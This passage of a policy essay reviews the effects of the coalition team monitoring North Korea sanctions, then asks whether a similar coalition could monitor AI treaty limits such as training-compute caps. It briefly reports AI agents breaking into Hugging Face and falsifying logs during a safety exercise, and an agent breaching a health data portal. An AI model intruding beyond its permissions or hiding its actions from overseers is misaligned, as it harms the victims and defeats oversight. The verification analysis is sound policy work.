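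The EU acted 26 days after the third report. That is also fast for a decision that all 27 members must agree to, so its officials had probably begun work on the listings before publication. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands belong to both the EU and the monitoring team and could have given the same information to each. The choice of targets also suggests that the EU did not work mainly from the report. The team devoted case studies to Russia Post, the Interstate Migration Center, the Sodeystvie college and a Russian company called Modul-T, and none of them is among the EU's seven new targets, though the EU may already sanction them for other reasons.

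The reports may be more useful as evidence than as a source of names to sanction. Companies can ask the EU's courts to strike down their listings, so the EU needs reasons it can disclose, and a published report lets it cite a fact without exposing anyone's intelligence. The EU still uses the old panel's work this way. Its listing reasons in a December 2025 decision (Official Journal of the EU, 2025) cite the panel's March 2024 report on activity at the Yongbyon nuclear site. The monitoring team had published two reports by then, but neither was mainly about the nuclear programme.

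### Investigations in Argentina and Pakistan

The third report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team ends with an annex titled "Actions Resulting from MSMT Reporting". The title attributes the actions to the team's reports, which is plausible for two countries outside the coalition.

Argentina opened an investigation into Antonia Doroganova, who allegedly helped launder IT workers' earnings through several payment accounts, and froze some assets. Pakistani authorities opened a case against Syeda Aliya Batool Zaidi for allegedly supplying the workers with forged identity documents. The country's Federal Investigation Agency is also investigating two men, Syed Sohail Mehdi and Syed Kazim. Greig, who describes both sets of cases, adds that in January 2026, less than three months after the second report, American officials were already talking about measures in Argentina and a detention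 in Pakistan.

These cases are stronger evidence of the reports' influence than the October sanctions, because neither government belongs to the team or is likely to have been investigating the same people already. But the United States may have prompted the cases through its embassies, with or without a report. There is no public record of a conviction so far.

The evidence from Laos and Vietnam is weaker. The 19 people whom Laos confirmed had all left by 2025, so most or all had probably gone before the team published their names in October of that year. Laotian officials had also been surveilling IT workers in the capital, Vientiane, and North Korea responded by moving them to Vang Vieng, a provincial town. The team also counts Vietnam among the countries that took meaningful steps, but Greig describes only American sanctions on companies and people there, not any action by the Vietnamese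 government.

The United States has gone furthest with prosecutions. UA.News' *US sanctions 10 individuals and company over North Korean IT scheme*, which summarises a report in The Hill, says the Justice Department arrested two Americans in October 2026, charged ten people linked to China and two unnamed defendants, and seized nearly 190 computers. The case involved more than 70 American companies. But American prosecutors brought such cases before the team existed. In May 2024, for example, they charged Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept laptops at her home so that North Koreans could appear to be working from the United States.

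None of the Chinese banks in the second report has announced that it closed the accounts the team listed. Banks rarely discuss their customers, so some may have closed the accounts without announcing it. The team could ask the banks what happened to the accounts and publish the answers.

### Have the breaches fallen?

*US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (O'Kane, 2026) quotes the American claim that North Korea stole another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after the second report, bringing the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion.

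Whether thefts fell after the report depends on whether the Bybit theft is counted. The hackers stole an average of about $183 million a month from January to September 2025 and about $133 million a month over the next three months, a fall of about a quarter. But the earlier figure includes $1.4 billion from Bybit, an amount that Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* also reports. Without Bybit, the average before the report was only about $28 million a month, so thefts rose almost fivefold. Neither comparison shows whether the report had any effect.

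The evidence on workers is also inconclusive. About 10,000 new North Korean workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026, while the team published two reports. The report devoted to overseas labour did not come out until September 2026, and there are no figures yet for the months since. The temporary return of 10,000 to 20,000 workers from China began in 2023, before the team existed.

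The number of host countries is an uncertain guide too. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* reports the panel's finding that North Koreans worked in around 40 countries in 2023. The team counts at least 17. Workers may have left smaller host countries, or the team may have applied a stricter standard of proof.

Some of the increased pressure on North Korean IT workers is unrelated to the reports. China had tightened its controls on them by July 2025, after one allegedly stole military secrets, and the team did not publish its report on the workers until October. China appears to have acted to protect itself, though the result was what the sanctions require.

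The North Koreans also adapted, for example by leasing the building in Sinuiju, on their own side of the border, for IT work. This would reduce the number of workers in China, which a government that counted only workers abroad would record as a success, but it would not necessarily reduce their earnings. It could also reduce the number of breaches, since the duty to send workers home does not cover people already in North Korea.

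Of the major breaches, only ammunition deliveries seem to have fallen substantially after a report on them. But Ukraine's military intelligence attributed the drop to North Korea's shrinking stocks, and nobody has suggested that the eleven governments' report led Russia to stop ordering shells.

Crediting the team with a change in any of these totals would require knowing what would have happened without it. The reports came out alongside American prosecutions, new sanctions and Chinese police work, all of which could affect the same workers and money launderers. Better monitoring also finds thefts and workers that earlier investigations missed, so the recorded total can rise while the real one falls. And if a broker turns down a North Korean customer after reading a report, that refusal doesn't appear in the statistics.

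North Korea has exploited this difficulty. According to The Korea Times, its reply to the October statement said that Western governments lacked the "means and ability to prove the effectiveness of their sanctions". North Korea is right that nobody has proved the effect on the totals, but this is not evidence that the sanctions are futile. The frozen assets in Argentina show that a report can have at least a minor practical effect.

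### How much depends on Washington?

Governments have been selective about which findings they act on. All eleven targets the US Treasury sanctioned in October 2026 were connected with IT work, much of which defrauds American employers. It sanctioned none of them for shipping ammunition or building drones. The EU, with a war on its border, concentrated on people and companies that help Russia or do business between Russia and North Korea.

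None of the eighteen American and EU targets is Chinese, although the team believes that most of North Korea's overseas workers are in China and that Chinese banks have helped to launder the money. Washington has taken some action over links to China, including the charges against ten people. But sanctions on one of the big Chinese state banks would also hurt American companies, and no American president has imposed them over North Korea. A more detailed report on China is unlikely by itself to persuade Washington to do so.

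American support for the team has so far lasted longer than 38 North feared in April 2025. That October, within days of the second report, President Trump said he would like to meet Kim Jong Un and mentioned sanctions as something he could offer. His government still signed the report. It promoted the findings at the UN in January 2026, imposed sanctions in March and October, and endorsed a statement that again demanded North Korea's "complete, verifiable, and irreversible denuclearization".

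That record reflects a policy that Trump could reverse at any time. The founding statement does not oblige the United States to supply intelligence, sign reports or punish anyone named in them. If the United States left, the other ten members could continue and the EU could keep its own list, but they would probably lose much of their information on Russia and China. Banks outside Europe would also have less reason to check the names, because they mainly worry about losing access to the dollar.

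South Korea is the other member whose politics matter most. Lee Jae-myung, who favours dialogue with the North, became president less than a week after the first report, but his government signed the next two. Neither South Korea nor the United States has yet had to choose between publishing the reports and holding serious talks with North Korea. If such talks began, North Korea would presumably ask both governments to stop publishing them.

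## Could a coalition monitor AI rules in the same way?

The team monitors rules that bind every UN member, and Russia and China voted for all of them. No comparable worldwide rule on AI exists. If the eleven participating states started monitoring AI now, they could describe what companies and governments were building, but they could not report a breach, because no government has made a binding promise to the others to limit its AI development.

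### What governments had agreed by November 2026

The United States and China, where most of the leading developers work, have agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. Beijing confirmed the plan after President Trump's state visit to China in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to add a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They intend it for AI-related incidents, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* adds that China's foreign ministry scheduled the next round of talks for November. The American government calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

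According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that month that the dialogue should let each government warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither plan would limit what AI systems anyone may build.

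Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even a warning channel would require both governments to first make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones deserve a warning. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries can achieve.

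When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. China also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, so the UN cannot set binding limits on AI while the US holds its present view.

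On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check its controls, and to put a board committee in charge of the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method. They did concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The auditors report to each company's board, so other governments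 might never learn what they found.

The EU has gone further and passed a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication) to train it. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. These powers cover American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. But the Act does not limit how much computation developers can use for training, and it does not cover purely military systems or research on models that have not reached the market.

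Two international bodies work on AI, but neither investigates anyone. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess research for governments, so it has little in common with the Panel of Experts on North Korea despite the similar name. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in India that "science can inform us, but humans must decide," according to Voice&Data's *UN chief calls for science-based global AI governance* (2026).

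The other is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It began in November 2024, a month after the monitoring team, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, in 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The ten members, listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance document, on how to run automated tests of language models and compare the results.

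Seven of the ten members also belong to the monitoring team, and the EU represents three more of the team's states (Germany, Italy and the Netherlands), leaving only New Zealand without a seat. Governments that wanted to monitor AI together could therefore start from a group that already meets. That group includes Kenya and Singapore, while the monitoring team has no African or Southeast Asian member. But the institutes work on measurement methods and are not tasked with catching violators, and China is not a member.

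### Who would monitor an agreement?

Researchers have drafted the kind of treaty that governments lack. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, as a threat to human survival. The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require official approval for training above 10²². Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

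A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Those two would be the first members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates the monitoring. For every training run above the lower threshold, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing.

Unlike the team, the monitors in Scher and colleagues' draft would have powers that every party had accepted. That makes them more like the UN panel, except in a deadlock. The panel dropped a finding when its experts disagreed, whereas under the draft a training run would not start if the inspectors disagreed.

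The draft's rules for inspecting suspected secret sites are less carefully written. The Executive Council approves these "challenge inspections", and it needs consensus for any new step. Taken by themselves, these clauses would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory.

The Security Council has no part in governing the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention its permanent members as examples of states that would join only if the terms suited their security and economic interests. Their precedents for the articles on governance, training limits and chip declarations come from arms control, such as the American-Soviet missile treaties and the 1922 limits on warships, and do not include the North Korea team.

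Two related papers also assume that monitors would have a mandate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the MIRI draft and uses the example of a technical body with staff from certain signatory countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, considers how a well-resourced state might try to defeat the monitors. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strict export controls and protects its models from theft. An American government that believed this would have little reason to join any monitoring coalition.

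### Five conditions

The team's record suggests five conditions that a coalition needs in order to monitor a rule without a mandate.

| Condition | North Korea sanctions | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule agreed beforehand | Ten binding resolutions | None worldwide |
| Breaches visible from outside | Often: ships, missile debris, cryptocurrency transfers | Buildings are visible; what the chips inside compute is not |
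| Evidence in members' hands | Intelligence, company data | Intelligence, chip sales records, company data |
| Monitors who are not the monitored | Largely met | Not met if the United States belongs |
| Members able to act on findings | Sanctions and prosecutions | Export controls and EU law, but little against members' own developers |

The wording of the rule also matters. Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits because these prevent disputes about interpretation. Their proposed ban on dangerous research would be much harder for a coalition to monitor, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leaves open which research governments should forbid. If eleven governments had to decide whether a Chinese paper on algorithms broke the rule, China could object that they were enforcing their own reading of it. The same objection applies to the team's broad reading of the ban on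 military training, but it is much weaker against the team's finding on the oil cap.

How much outsiders can see also depends on the rule. VOA recalls that nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise with OpenAI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Violations of a rule against such intrusions would leave evidence in the countries where they happen, much as North Korean missiles left wreckage in Ukraine. The victim can keep that evidence and show it to a coalition without anyone else's permission. But a victim may not know whose agent it was, and the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity.

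A coalition would have better commercial evidence on AI than the team has on North Korea, because companies in some of its likely member countries help make what a violator needs. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, Dutch and Japanese companies build the machines that make them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, so a coalition could probably work with it more easily than a UN body could, though China would resent this.

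The models themselves may be harder to examine. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was still restricting its Mythos model to selected partners, such as large technology companies and banks, though it had just added another 150 organisations. A foreign institute could test such a model only with the developer's consent. Not every member would want to publish what it learned, either. In a post that AISI summarises, Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible but would withhold details that could help someone build weapons or attack a model.

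The hardest condition to meet is that the monitors should not have to investigate themselves. The team seldom has to, because the main violators are outside it. All six companies that signed the White House accord on AI are American, so an AI coalition that included the United States would have to investigate its most powerful member's companies or, more likely, would avoid doing so. If the coalition excluded the United States, it would lose its best intelligence and much of its knowledge of chip sales.

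Arms control offers one way around this. Under the missile treaties that Scher and colleagues cite, the United States and the Soviet Union each accepted procedures that let the other check on them. The inspectors were not neutral, but they had a strong reason to look hard. But mutual inspection works only while both sides take part. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, American inspectors could not return.

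States without leading developers could do some of the work instead. Most EU members have no large AI developer to protect, and the European Commission already has legal powers over American companies. Kenya and Singapore would have even less of a stake. These states could lead inquiries into American data centres, but they would probably depend on American data, which Washington could stop supplying whenever it disliked the results.

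Members' ability to act is just as uneven. Chip controls are their strongest means of pressure on a country that imports its chips. But the United States already restricts sales to China, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new curbs in November 2026. Washington cannot threaten China with restrictions that are already in place. The EU could fine an American developer under its own law, but a coalition's other members would mostly have to persuade Washington to act. Breaches of AI rules are also much harder to remedy afterwards. A bank can still freeze stolen money months after the theft, but nobody can untrain a model, and its owner can copy it before anyone responds.

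### A hypothetical breach

Suppose that most states, including the United States and China, sign a treaty that bans using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A council whose permanent members have vetoes must renew the inspectors' mandate each year, and one of those members vetoes the renewal. The inspections end, but the cap has no end date and still binds everyone, as the North Korea sanctions do. Several other parties form a coalition to continue the monitoring. They suspect that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in the country that cast the veto is breaking the cap.

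If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, all the chips together perform 4 × 10¹⁹. The assumed speed per chip is about 40 per cent of the peak that Scher and colleagues give for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the combined speed, the data centre could reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips and for the much lower limit in the MIRI draft. The power figures are based on an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

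| Chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 495 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 289 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours |

A high cap is far easier to monitor from outside than a low one. An isolated site with 1,000 chips would take eight years to break a cap of 10²⁶, so the coalition could ignore it. The same site could break a cap of 10²⁴ in a month while drawing no more power than an ordinary factory. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored facility.

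The coalition in this case could collect four kinds of evidence without entering the site.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The size of the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines; from its heat, whether it is running | How many chips it holds, and what they are doing |
| Chip sales | Whether the owner bought about 100,000 chips, at a cost of some $3 billion | Smuggled or home-made chips, and where the chips went after delivery |
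| Power use | Whether the load fits 100,000 busy chips | Whether they are training a new model or running existing ones |
| Insiders | The purpose, size and dates of a training run | Whether the insider is right, and honest |
| Access to the site | The training code, the logs and the number of operations | Work that the operator did elsewhere, and records it destroyed |

Satellite images, sales data and power data could together show that the site very likely holds about 100,000 working chips. That would not prove a breach, because the treaty caps training runs but does not forbid owning chips. Over a full year the site could perform nearly 13 × 10²⁶ operations, so an illegal run would take up only 8 per cent of its time. The operator could say that the chips were answering customers' questions, and outsiders could not disprove this. To rule out an illegal run, the coalition would have to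 account for at least 92 per cent of the site's computing.

Outside evidence would be better at ruling out breaches at smaller sites. An isolated data centre with 5,000 chips would need 19 months to reach the cap. If satellites had recorded its opening a year ago, the coalition could be confident that the data centre had not broken the cap by itself. But the owner might have linked it to other sites, which satellite images would not show.

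An insider could settle what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so a training team would be small enough for a coalition to know many of its members by name. But the host government would know them too. Without inspectors in the country, the coalition could offer a witness little beyond asylum, and it would have trouble checking the witness's story, whereas the researchers who interviewed North Korean building workers in Russia could compare 21 accounts.

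Inspectors at the site could compare the code and logs with the number of chips and the power bill. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, because technology for checking a chip's work remotely is at an early stage. A coalition without a mandate would have to ask for this access from the same host that has just vetoed the inspectors.

The UN panel had the same problem with the containers on the *Angara*, but weapons eventually turn up on a battlefield. A model would leave comparable evidence only if its owner released it or somebody stole it. Even then, outsiders might not be able to tell how much computing went into it. Scher and colleagues note that public data allow confident estimates for only some of the well-known models in their chart.

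Errors would matter more under a cap on AI training than they do under the arms embargo. The team's ammunition total was probably too high, but Russia would have breached the embargo with a single shell. Under a cap, an estimate that is double the true figure can make a legal training run look like a breach. The yearly limit on oil is a better comparison. That finding was convincing because the estimate was more than double the limit. An AI coalition would need a similar margin, as well as proof that the chips were training a model.

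A coalition monitoring AI rules would also have to work much faster than the sanctions team. A 29-day training run could begin and end between any two of the team's reports. Even under the MIRI draft, governments would update their chip registers only every 90 days, which is long enough for three such runs in a row.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to explain why delay is so harmful. In the model, two rival countries pause the development of frontier AI. Computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that restarts in secret can reach the old frontier, and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's numerical example, the two countries have reason to keep cooperating only until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers depend on the example's assumptions. Still, thirteen months passed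 between the closing of the UN panel and the team's first report, and a gap that long would take up more than two thirds of the 18.9 months.

The cap would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a legal training run of about 10²⁵ operations could therefore produce a model that once took 10²⁶. The coalition could point this out but could not lower the cap without the agreement of the council where the veto was cast. The monitors of the North Korea sanctions do not have this problem, because an artillery shell is as dangerous today as it was in 2006, when the sanctions began.

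### Would a coalition be worth having?

Supporters could argue that once the inspectors have gone, the choice is between incomplete monitoring and none. Without a coalition, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence, and many have very little. The largest training runs need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of power, so a coalition could at least tell everyone where a large breach was and wasn't possible. Its members could also slow a suspected violator by stopping chip deliveries, without having to prove that it had completed a run.

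The most serious argument against coalition monitoring is that a false alarm could destroy the agreement. A wrong figure in a report on North Korean labour does little damage, but a false report that a rival is secretly training a forbidden model could persuade other governments to abandon the cap and start their own training runs. The accusers would also gain commercially if their companies competed with the rival's. Neutral governments would notice this, and the accused would probably call the coalition a cover for industrial espionage. Scher and colleagues accept that even monitoring under a treaty risks leaking sensitive information.

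The argument against using a coalition to monitor a cap on training runs seems stronger, unless the coalition has reliable insiders or keeps some access to sites. With outside evidence alone, it would usually know that a country could have broken the rule but not whether it had. A coalition would be considerably more useful for rules on harmful incidents, because the victims could supply much of the evidence.

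### What a treaty could settle in advance

Governments could remove some of these obstacles while they still agree. The simplest step is to give the monitor a mandate that does not expire. It would continue until the parties voted to close it, so a veto would keep it running instead of ending it. Its budget would need the same protection, since opponents could otherwise attack its funding, as they have with the UN's Syrian investigators.

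The Council's request that states cooperate with the panel did not carry over to the team. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving every party its own right to receive the chip registers and to request an inspection. If the central inspectors stopped work, a coalition of parties would still have both rights. A government could refuse to let the coalition's inspectors in, but that refusal would itself be a breach that anybody could see.

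The rule for approving inspections matters too. Scher and colleagues take the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for challenge inspections. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. This prevents one powerful state from blocking an inspection alone, which it could do in a council that decides by consensus.

A treaty could also forbid things that outsiders can see. If it required governments to declare every large data centre, satellite images and sales records that revealed an undeclared site would be enough to show a breach in the invented case of the 100,000 chips, whatever the chips were computing. The duty to report oil deliveries to North Korea has already helped to expose breaches in this way.

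The cap could fall by a fixed proportion each year unless the parties agreed otherwise, so that a deadlock would not leave it too loose. But a coalition could see less from outside as the cap fell. If it fell for two years at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days. A permanent right of access to the sites would therefore be even more necessary with a falling cap than with a fixed one.

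The choice of investigators is the hardest to settle by treaty. The UN panel's former coordinator wanted experts to stay out of cases that involved their own countries, and an AI monitor could adopt the same rule. American experts would then examine Chinese sites, and Chinese experts would examine American ones, each alongside colleagues from states without leading developers. But a country that cast a veto would probably withdraw its experts. If China did so, the coalition would lose the people with the strongest motive to investigate American companies.
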